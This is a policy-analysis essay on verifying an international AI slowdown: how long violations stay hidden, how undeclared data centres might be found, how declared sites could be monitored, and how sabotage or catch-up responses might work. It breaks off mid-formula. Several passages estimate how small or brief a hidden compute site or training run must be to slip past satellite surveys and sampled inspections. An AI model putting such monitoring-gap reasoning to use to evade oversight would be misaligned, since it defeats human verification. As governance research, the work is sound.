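The formulas apply to places that inspectors visit. The best-known violations of arms control agreements happened mostly in places where they did not.

| Violation | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | About 2 to 2.5 years, until July 1983 | Satellite photographs |
| Soviet biological weapons | 4 years from 1975 until the first sign, 14 until strong evidence | An accident, then a defector |
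| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 9 years, until 1991 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors with new powers |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | 1 to 2 years of construction, until August 2002 | An opposition group in exile |

The figure for Krasnoyarsk comes from the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret American report that the CIA has since released in part. The radar was already half built when American analysts first saw it. To estimate when work had begun, they compared it with two similar Soviet radars whose construction they had followed, in one case from groundbreaking. The lag they estimated is longer than Dewey's 18 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), a news report on the Soviet admission, says that construction had begun "a decade ago", which would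 make the lag nearly four years. The analysts' estimate is more trustworthy because they derived it from the state of the building.

The radar's receiver was to be 86 metres high and 95 metres long, but its size alone did not reveal it. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the delay in detection to cloud and the long Arctic night. Even on the day analysts first saw the transmitter, cloud covered the receiver. The Soviet government, which had claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, took more than six years after the discovery to admit the violation.

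The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, provided for no inspectors. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments suspected a weapons programme, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the dispute went on for years. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described its scale. Evidence that was hard to explain away had come ten years after the first sign. If an agreement treats the first sign of a violation as detection, its response time has to allow for such a delay.

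The IAEA regularly checked declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there. More frequent visits of the same kind would not have helped, because the inspectors had no access to the secret work and so had almost no chance of finding it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered the programme within months.

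In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told the press about the plant at Natanz. Western intelligence services may have known of the site earlier, so the true lag could be shorter. But the plant was part of a secret centrifuge programme that Iran later said it had begun in 1985, so the programme stayed out of public view for about 17 years.

No routine inspection of a declared site ended any of these concealments. The four cases are weak evidence of how long a typical violation lasts, because historians remember the long ones and nobody can count the violations that were never found. But the cases show that a large government project can stay hidden for years, and that its discovery may depend on someone deciding to talk.

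### Finding an undeclared AI site

A hidden AI project needs a building full of chips, and the chips need electricity and cooling. Analysts search satellite images for the equipment that supplies both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations as signs of a large data centre. Chinese substations are harder to recognize because they are often inside plain rectangular buildings.

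Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these signs fade as a site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on small buildings: about 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
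| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. A site with 10,000 needs only about 2,000 m² of floor space, so a row of cooling towers beside it looks out of place. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

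The 10 MW figure is uncertain because it draws on a test that included only four data centres below that size. The test used Joshua Clymer's program for telling data centres from other buildings. The program recognized every data centre above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest site that anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. The evidence about cooling equipment supports the same general pattern, but not an exact boundary at 10 MW.

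According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre runs AI, and analysts may confuse data centres with other industrial buildings. Infrared images could help, because a building full of busy chips stays at nearly the same temperature all day. Electricity records would also leave many candidates. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load. Inspectors would have to visit many buildings where no violation was taking place, or get information from someone who knew which one mattered.

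Analysts can also start by tracing chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough but high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden project. If each chip were as fast as an H100, a million would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 H100s each.

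Verifiers can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The data centres that Epoch AI had located by November 2025 held only about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The share is low partly because Epoch AI chose to map the largest sites first. It now covers 99 sites, and even the smallest are around 50 MW, several times the size at which detection becomes difficult. Governments that joined an agreement would have to declare their sites, which would leave far fewer to look for.

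Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. This range matters because 10,000 chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP, one of the proposed caps, in 29 days. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to find but needs more than nine months for the same run. A violator could link ten such sites, with some loss of speed, but the discovery of any one could expose the violation. If each site had a 5% chance of discovery in any quarter, the chance of at least one being found in that quarter would be about 40%.

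### From the chance of finding a site to the lag

These studies estimate whether analysts could find a site but provide little information about how soon. The construction period gives some indication of the delay. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. Analysts monitoring for construction during that time could find the site before the first chip was running, and the other parties could respond before any forbidden training began. A smaller project in an existing building would give much less warning.

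The inspection formula gives a rough estimate of how long a site stays hidden once it is running. Suppose analysts survey a country from space every three months and have a 10% chance of recognizing a well-hidden site each time. They would take 30 months on average to find it, and five and a half years to have a 90% chance of finding it. If chip records and insiders each add an independent 10% chance per quarter, the combined chance is 27% per quarter. The average then falls to 11 months, and a 90% chance of detection takes two years. The percentages are invented, but they show why the parties would want several unrelated sources of evidence.

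Even these figures may be optimistic, because repeated surveys are not independent. An analyst who mistakes a data centre for a warehouse in March will probably make the same mistake in June. Insiders are valuable because their knowledge does not depend on what the building looks like, although a smaller site has fewer of them.

The problem would shrink if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because a few companies make almost all the leading chips and the machines for producing them. Undeclared sites could then use only chips that existed before the agreement, and inspectors could concentrate on finding those. But a violator that had set aside a large stock in advance would not need new chips.

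### Catching misuse at a declared site

A violator may instead use a data centre that the other parties already know about. Inspectors then have to find out what the chips inside it are doing and check for chips that the owner has not declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors compare the building with its design documents and search areas that supposedly contain no chips.

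Periodic or surprise visits would be the easiest method to start with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but notes that they need many inspectors and cannot monitor continuously. Without continuous monitoring, inspectors could easily miss a short violation. A declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. Inspectors who came on one random day each quarter and saw only what was running at the time would have about a 3% chance of arriving during the run. To detect the run afterwards, they would need records that the operator could not alter.

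Continuous workload monitoring would provide such records. Cameras would show whether anyone had moved or tampered with the chips. Sensors would measure the chips' power use and the data passing between them. Inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared work on equipment they trusted and check that the results matched.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to do this without showing inspectors all the data. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would compute a hash of the traffic, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data and the inspectors would keep the codes. The inspectors could later demand the data for any period, and a secure facility acceptable to both sides would check that the data matched the codes and showed no violation. Other equipment would block attempts to smuggle results out in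 ways the codes would not reveal.

The recording would be immediate, so the detection lag would depend on how much of the record inspectors checked and how quickly. Suppose they demanded a random 1% of hours and could recognize a forbidden run from any single hour of it. With τ as one hour and *p* as 1%, the average lag would be 100 hours, or about four days, and they would have a 90% chance of detecting the run within ten days. The secure facility would need additional time for its analysis. Inspectors would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a 29-day run on 10,000 chips. They would miss a three-day run on 100,000 chips almost half the time, so they would have to check more of the record at the largest sites.

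This calculation depends on equipment that a government could not fool, and no one has yet shown that such equipment works against a determined state. Until then, the parties could rely more on people. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in August 2026 by the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", which would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. AI agents could search this material for signs of a violation. Inspectors would see internal models as well as deployed ones, but their access would expose trade secrets to a rival.

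There is a precedent for stationing inspectors at a site. Thirty Americans lived beside the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). If a forbidden missile had left through that gate, they could have known the same day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working inside companies could also check pacing commitments.

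The proposal for Whole-Lab Inspection gives no figure for the delay, which would depend heavily on the kind of violation. A big training run occupies thousands of chips and appears in the company's job records as soon as it starts, so inspectors who read those records daily should notice it within days. The proposal compares hiding such a run to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller seeing it, which is a fair comparison for large runs on declared chips. Violations of a limit on how much research AI may do would be harder to spot, because permitted and forbidden experiments can look alike. Inspectors might need weeks or months to see a pattern, and longer if staff kept the important decisions out of the company's systems.

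The inspectors would also see only the companies they were allowed to enter. In the LessWrong discussion under *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a reader objected that inspectors would not be allowed into a classified government site. The reply was that governments could find large stocks of chips by auditing the supply chain, and could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as grounds for sabotage. That addresses known sites that stay closed, but not sites that no one has found. Strict inspection of declared laboratories would also give a government that meant to cheat more reason to build a hidden one. For such a government, the relevant delay is the months or years that an undeclared site might stay hidden, however quickly inspectors could catch a violation at a declared site.

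## Step three: what a response can still undo

Finding a hidden site early is of little use if the violator can avoid or withstand the response. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument in "After Detection—What?" (Foreign Affairs, January 1961). Negotiators were then focused on detecting secret nuclear tests, and Iklé wanted them to study just as carefully how a violator might escape the penalty. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his central claim that detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

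### What a violator has to fear

A year earlier, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) had listed the possible consequences of discovery. World opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might react politically. It might also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more.

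Restoring the old situation does not deter much either. If nobody notices the violation, the violator gains, and if somebody does, it is back where it started. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose successful cheating is worth *G* and the other parties have a probability *p* of responding in time. If they only restore the old situation, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* on average, which is positive unless they are certain to succeed. If they also impose a penalty *L*, cheating stops paying when

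*L* ≥ *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The penalty need only be a ninth of the gain if the chance of a timely response is 90%, but it has to be three times the gain if that chance is 25%.

Punishment also harms the party that inflicts it. Iklé called for a "double sacrifice", in which the injured country shows that it will pay for more weapons and accept the risk of a sharper arms race. A violator may doubt that the injured country will do either. Company A would face the same problem, because it joined the pact to gain time for safety work and would lose that time by racing.

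Iklé is a little too pessimistic about restoration. A violator has paid for a secret project and also loses whatever it gained from the other side's restraint. If both parties prefer the agreement to a race, a return to racing is itself a penalty, as it often is in formal models of such agreements.

### Two slow responses

The American responses to two treaty violations, the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, bear out much of what Iklé feared. The 9M729 was a Russian cruise missile that broke the INF treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The dates in the table come from Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, and from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

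| Stage | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence to formal finding | July 1983 to February 1985 (19 months) | 2008 to July 2014 (about 6 years) |
| Finding to decision on a response | To May 1986 (15 months) | To December 2017 (3 years 5 months) |
| Decision to outcome | To September 1989, when Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar (3 years 4 months) | To August 2019, when the treaty lapsed (20 months) |

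The Soviet government seems to have expected Washington to spot the radar quickly and treat it as a minor technical breach, so near-certain detection did not deter Moscow. In 1986, President Reagan responded to Soviet violations mostly by continuing weapons programmes already under way, and Koch and colleagues found no measure aimed specifically at the radar. In March 1987 he called compliance an essential condition for future agreements, but he signed the INF treaty nine months later while the radar was still standing.

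The response was slow, but the radar still came down, and the Soviet Union lost everything it had gained from it. Washington refused every compromise, including an offer to turn the site into an international space centre, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. The United States also had time to respond, because a radar of this type took five to seven years to build and this one was still unfinished when American congressmen visited it in 1987. By February 1993, almost ten years after the discovery, the receiver building was down from 19 storeys to five, and satellite photographs from 2017 show that the whole radar is gone.

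The response did not remove the missile. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia disguised the tests by flying the missile long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and short distances from a mobile one. For five years Russian officials denied the violation and pressed for details that would have revealed how the Americans had found out. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, a year before Washington settled on a plan of further talks, economic measures against the firms involved and research on an American equivalent. Russia still had several battalions of the missiles when the treaty lapsed.

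James Mattis, the US defense secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would give Russia no significant military advantage. If he was right, the delay was tolerable by Nitze's standard, though it let Russia build a banned weapon while the United States kept to the treaty.

The study by Koch and colleagues also covers German rearmament after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea. Deterrence failed in all four cases, and only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation corrected. Because they picked cases in which a government had cheated, we can't tell from their study how often the fear of a response prevents cheating. Their advice to identify likely violations and choose responses in advance is still sound, because in both cases in the table Washington spent more than a year deciding what to do after formally finding a violation.

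### A budget for the response time

Response time has four parts:

response time = confirming + deciding + acting + taking effect.

Company A took three months, or 13 weeks, to respond to B. The table splits those weeks into the four parts and compares them with the time a response would have taken if A had prepared it before any violation. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Unprepared | Prepared |
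|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | A or an inspector checks the engineer's story | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Deciding | Managers and lawyers choose a response | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Acting | A moves staff and chips back to its suspended project | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Taking effect | The project returns to full speed | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Total | | 13 weeks | 5 weeks |

If a violation takes a year to give B a decisive lead, preparation raises the longest acceptable detection lag from 39 weeks to 47. Preparation matters more when progress is fast. If both companies move at twice that pace, B has a decisive lead after 26 weeks, and A learns of the violation in week 22. Without preparation, A responds nine weeks too late. Preparation cuts the delay to one week, so the pact would also need faster detection.

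Confirmation is quicker if inspectors already have the right to visit a suspected site within days. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) proposes such a rapid challenge process for an agreement between the United States and China, with consequences both governments have agreed in advance. The evidence also has to convince people outside the accusing government. Roberts recalls that many American allies lost confidence in Washington's evidence after the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. A joint technical body would start with more credibility than either government's intelligence service.

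Decisions take longer when many governments have to agree. Roberts points out that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's, because the violations did not threaten them. A two-party pact avoids that problem, although each government may still be divided internally.

Hurrying the first two stages increases the risk of punishing an innocent party. The parties could reduce that risk by starting with a step that is easy to reverse. For example, they could require the owner of a suspected site to pause all large training runs there for two weeks while inspectors investigate. An innocent owner would lose two weeks of computing, and a violator would make no progress at that site during the investigation.

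Some violations are too fast even for a prepared response. Ten thousand hidden H100-equivalents can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, so a five-week response could not stop the run even if another party learned of it on the first day. If models become dangerous only at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chips need 289 days, and the other parties have about 254 days to find the project in time to stop it.

### What each response removes

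Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a project directly if those failed. Daley suggests enhancing inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. The table compares the main options. Its times are rough estimates, counted from the decision to act. The times for shutting down sites and deleting models assume that the violator or its government cooperates.

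| Response | Time to take effect | What the violator loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced inspection | Days to weeks | Secrecy at the inspected sites | Everything it has built |
| Resuming development | Weeks to months | Some of the future growth of its lead | Its existing lead |
| Cutting off markets | Weeks to months | Revenue | Its chips and models |
| Cutting off new chips | Months to years | Future computing power | The chips it already has |
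| Shutting down computing sites | Hours to days | Unfinished runs and the means to use a model at scale | Copies of finished models |
| Deleting models | Hours | The copies that inspectors find | Hidden copies and know-how |
| Sabotage or force | Minutes to months | Whatever the attack destroys | Sites and copies that no one has found |

The mildest responses tend to be slow or to leave the violator's capabilities intact. A government that escalates gradually from diplomacy to a shutdown may run out of time. If a violation takes only weeks to matter, the agreement would have to require a shutdown as soon as inspectors confirm the violation. Companies have fewer options than governments. Company A can resume development, publicize the breach or sue, but it cannot lawfully attack company B's data centre and would need a court or a government to close it.

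Resuming development also does less than the inequality suggests. After eight months B is four months of frontier progress ahead, and if both companies then run at full speed, it stays four months ahead. If B's lead also speeds up its research, the lead keeps growing. In the earlier example of that feedback, B is 5.7 months ahead when A returns to full speed. B then reaches the decisive six-month lead in about 20 days, compared with about ten if A had done nothing, so A's response delays B by about ten days. To deny B its benefit, a response has to slow B down as well as let A speed up.

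### Why a model is harder to remove than a missile

The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles under the INF treaty, and inspectors could count them. A missile silo stays in one place, and the other side can see from space that a crew has blown it up. Even a slow response to an illegal silo can therefore remove the whole violation.

Daley writes that a regime which detects a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A trained model is a file of numbers, and a trillion numbers stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch a company delete the file from its servers, but they cannot establish that no employee or government agency has another copy.

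The file still needs chips to run on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the trillion-number model. A violator with 10,000 chips could run about 600 copies, but with only 16 left it could run one. Shutting down computing sites therefore removes most of the economic and scientific benefit of a forbidden model, even when the file survives. It would also slow any attempt to use the model to train a better one.

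A response after training does not remove every danger. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, so a stolen or hidden copy could run on hardware that no inspector visits. One copy may be enough if the model can help design a weapon, or if the agreement was meant to prevent the existence of any model that humans might not control. The violator also keeps what its staff learned during training and any research the model has already done. The other parties can punish the violator and limit its use of the model, but they may be unable to restore the earlier situation. To deny the violator the benefit entirely, they have to stop the training run before it finishes.

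### Threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments would try to do that, with or without an agreement. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A government that feared a rival was close to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks) would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It might begin by secretly degrading training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The threat of sabotage would lead each side to hold back.

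Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that this is pre-emption rather than retaliation. The attacker acts before the model is finished, so it matters less that a finished model is easy to copy. Hendrycks and Khoja would attach the gravest threats to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement. Large data centres are hard to bury or defend, and the supply of advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

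Critics objected that the threat would not deter, because a government that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, which is roughly what it would lose to sabotage. This is Iklé's problem of heads and tails again. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a rival that carried on. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its sites, it might choose less provocative methods, and its refusal to negotiate would expose its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to delay a violator, but in making it they largely concede that being stopped is not much of a punishment.

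David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised another objection, that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that governments could set an earlier threshold if those projections proved wrong. An earlier threshold would help only if rivals could tell when it had been crossed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. It cites cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes as precedents. North Korea nonetheless has nuclear weapons, so sabotage may only delay a programme.

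The threshold is also vague. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, while AI development has none. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also finds that the proposal falls short of the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think ambiguity can work, and point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid even though Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. But an attack on a power grid is obvious once it happens, whereas a government watching a rival's AI laboratory from outside could mistake ordinary research for a recursion, or the reverse.

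According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if developers learn to block cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable. An agreement with inspections would make that threat safer by giving both sides better evidence and a milder first step. But inspections and missiles can't stop work at a site that no one has found.

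### Putting computing sites within the rival's reach

AI 2040, a scenario for an internationally negotiated slowdown, includes a plan that would make it possible to destroy chips without a war. Under its preferred path, Plan A, both powers keep building data centres during the slowdown, because spare computing power lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. If the agreement then collapsed, both sides would have far more chips to race with than they had when it began. One contributor estimates a roughly 50% chance that such a deal would break down or seriously degrade in its first ten years.

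Plan A therefore places new American data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither side could defend its sites there, but each could destroy its own chips before the other captured them. Both would then be left with a smaller stock of chips, agreed in advance and split between them in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

Billions of dollars' worth of chips next door might tempt the neighbour to seize them. According to the plan, an attacker would capture only scrap, and more distant sites would be worse because the owner might successfully defend them or neither side might bother to destroy them. The attacker would be left with scrap only if the owner were willing to destroy its chips and could do so faster than a surprise attack could take them.

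The plan works better against an open breakdown than against secret cheating, which it could even reward. Suppose each side has 10 million declared chips and one side also has 100,000 hidden ones, giving it a 1% advantage. If both sides lose their exposed sites and fall back on reserves of 500,000 chips each, the same hidden chips give it a 20% advantage. The reserves would have to be large enough that a plausible hidden stock could not give the cheating side a decisive advantage.

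### Keeping the ability to catch up

The parties could instead try to make any head start short-lived. Each would keep the staff, chips and unfinished research it needs to resume at full speed, and would use them if another party cheated. The time it takes to catch up is

lead ÷ (own speed − violator's speed).

Company A cannot catch up with B this way, because B already runs at full speed and A can only match it. A hidden project with few chips is easier to catch up with. In the earlier example, the project runs at 20% of frontier speed against an agreed 10%, so it is 1.2 months ahead after a year. If its rivals discover it then and need a month to restart, its lead grows to 1.3 months. Once they reach full speed, they gain 0.8 months on it every month and draw level in about seven weeks.

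Catching up is harder after a complete pause. The hidden project now gains at its full 20%, and the others may need six months to restart because their teams have broken up and their equipment is out of date. By the time they are back at full speed, the project's lead has grown to 3.6 months, which takes them another four and a half months to close. Catching up therefore takes ten and a half months from discovery, instead of about two and a half. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades and would restrict research as well as training, so its members might take far longer than six months to restart.

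The parties could shorten the restart by keeping research teams together and chips ready to run, but each of them could then break out of the agreement faster. The deeper the pause, the more such a reserve undermines it. Catching up also protects only a party's position relative to the violator. If the agreement was meant to prevent uncontrollable models, a party that catches up creates a second one.

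## Whether cheating pays when the delay is known

A company tempted to cheat can make the same estimates as its rivals. If company B knows that A will find out after five months and be back at full speed after eight, it can weigh eight months of extra gains against what it would lose later. Economists study this choice as a repeated game, in which the same parties repeatedly decide whether to cooperate and can react to what they have seen the others do.

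### When complying pays

Suppose B earns *c* a month while both companies comply, *t* a month while it cheats and A has not yet responded, and *p* a month once the agreement has collapsed. Cheating is tempting and collapse is unwelcome, so *t* is the largest of the three and *p* the smallest. B also prefers money now to money later. Its discount factor δ, a number slightly below 1, is the value today of one unit that arrives next month. Complying for ever is then worth

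*c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − δ).

Let *L* be the number of months from the start of the violation until A's response takes effect. B has no reason to cheat for only part of that time, because even one month of cheating will end the agreement. It therefore earns *t* for *L* months and *p* for ever after, which is worth

*t*(1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ) + *p*δ^*L*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ shows that complying is at least as good when *c* ≥ *t* − δ^*L*(*t* − *p*), or

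δ^*L* ≥ (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *p*).

The left side is the weight that B gives to everything after the response, and it shrinks as the delay grows. The right side divides B's monthly gain from cheating by its monthly loss when A responds. (In the previous section *L* stood for a penalty and *p* for a probability. Here they are a length of time and a payoff.)

With *t* = 5, *c* = 3 and *p* = 1, the right side is 2/4. If δ = 0.97, B values a payoff a year away at about 69% of the same payoff today. B then complies as long as the delay is at most ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.97, or about 23 months. If A responds after eight months, cheating is worth 62 in total and complying is worth 100, so B has a strong reason to keep the agreement.

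A head start can reverse that result. Suppose B's lead makes the race after discovery worth 2.5 a month to B instead of 1. The right side rises to 2/2.5, and the longest delay that still deters B falls to about seven months. Cheating is now worth 101 to B and complying 100, so A's eight-month delay is slightly too long. If A had prepared its response in advance and cut its response time from 13 weeks to five, the total delay would be just over six months, and B would comply.

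These delays equal the critical lag only if A can respond as soon as it has evidence. If A takes three months to respond, the critical lag is about 20 months without the head start and four with it. As the table shows, the delay depends strongly on what B can expect after discovery.

| B's position after discovery | Monthly payoff | Longest delay at which B complies |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, and paying a continuing penalty | 0 | 30 months |
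| Racing from level | 1 | 23 months |
| Racing with a small lead | 2 | 13 months |
| Racing with a larger lead | 2.5 | 7 months |
| As well off as under the agreement | 3 | None |

In practice, B's lead grows with the delay. If B's monthly payoff after discovery is 1 plus 0.1 for each month of secret work, the longest delay that still deters cheating is a little under 12 months, about half what it would be if B gained no lead.

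B's patience matters too. If δ were 0.9 a month, perhaps because B was short of cash, the longest delay would fall from 23 months to less than seven. Doubts about the agreement's future have a similar effect. Suppose the agreement has a 3% chance each month of collapsing for some unrelated reason, such as a change of government. B then has less to lose by ending it, and the longest delay halves from 23 months to about 11.

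### What earlier work on delay found

In most of the theory of repeated games, players see each other's moves immediately. *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) showed that cooperation can survive a delay if the players are patient enough. Suppose players move every month and learn of each other's moves within two months. They can treat January, April and July as one game, February, May and August as another, and March, June and September as a third. By April everyone knows what happened in January, so each game works like one without a delay, but with rounds three months apart.

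If news takes at most *K* periods to arrive, Fudenberg and colleagues divide play into *K* + 1 separate games, each with a discount factor of δ^(*K* + 1). Applying this to B's choice gives the same inequality as before, with *L* = *K* + 1. They also prove versions for random lags and for news that occasionally never arrives, which is harder because no player knows what the others have seen. But in all these games, a player's payoff each month depends only on what everyone does that month. The theory therefore leaves out any lasting advantage from secret work, which makes it too optimistic for AI.

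Illegal cartels face the same problem of enforcing a secret agreement, and some have left good records. In *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, Igami and Sugaya (2022) estimated whether complying with the vitamin cartels of the 1990s was profitable. The Swiss drug company Roche and 20 other producers had divided 16 vitamin markets by quota. According to the evidence Igami and Sugaya collected, the managers met every three months to check each other's reported sales against government trade statistics. A company that oversold could therefore expect about three months of extra profit before the others retaliated.

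Igami and Sugaya assumed that the companies valued a profit one year away at about 80% of the same profit today. On that assumption, cheating had probably become more profitable than complying in the vitamin C cartel by the time it collapsed in August 1995. Complying was still more profitable in the cartels for vitamins A and E and beta carotene, which lasted until American prosecutors ended them in 1999. With the same discounting, B's longest delays would be 37 months without the head start and 12 months with it.

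Four markets and an assumed discount factor are modest evidence, but they suggest that the inequality applies to real cartels. The vitamin C cartel failed because demand growth had slowed and Chinese producers outside the cartel had expanded, which made complying worth less, not because its members had become slower at catching cheats. An AI pact could fail in the same way if developers outside it caught up. However, an AI company that cheated would still have its model after the pact broke up, whereas a vitamin maker that cheated kept no lasting advantage once its cartel ended.

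### Two companies that share a danger

The payoffs in the repeated game are assumed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead derives them from how fast two companies develop AI and how dangerous the results are. Fudenberg and Koh built the model to find out when profit-seeking companies would slow down without being forced to, and published it in September, less than two weeks after Amodei's call for pacing.

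Each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race at full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so racing for two units of time adds two units of capability. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. Pacing means moving at speed *g* so that the models in use stay exactly on the threshold.

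The risk of a disaster depends on the more capable of the two companies. There is no risk while that company is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the chance of a disaster per unit of time is the hazard λ, which may rise with the company's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both companies, including one that kept the agreement.

A company with capability *A*₁ whose rival has capability *A*₂ earns profits at the rate e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance by the same amount. Both discount future profits at rate *r*.

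In the version with delay, a company releases each model a fixed time *L* after developing it. Until then, the model is internal, so the rival cannot see it and it brings neither profit nor danger. A company that starts racing in secret gains *L* units of capability before its first forbidden model appears, while its pacing rival gains only *gL*. The cheater then leads by *L*(1 − *g*), the head-start formula from step one with speeds of 1 and *g*. The rival starts racing too, but the lead never shrinks because neither company can go faster than 1.

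### The value of pacing and of cheating

While both companies pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh measure all values relative to a company's profits at the start, so pacing for ever is worth

*P*(0) = 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)].

Racing against a rival that paces for a time *L* and then races for ever is worth

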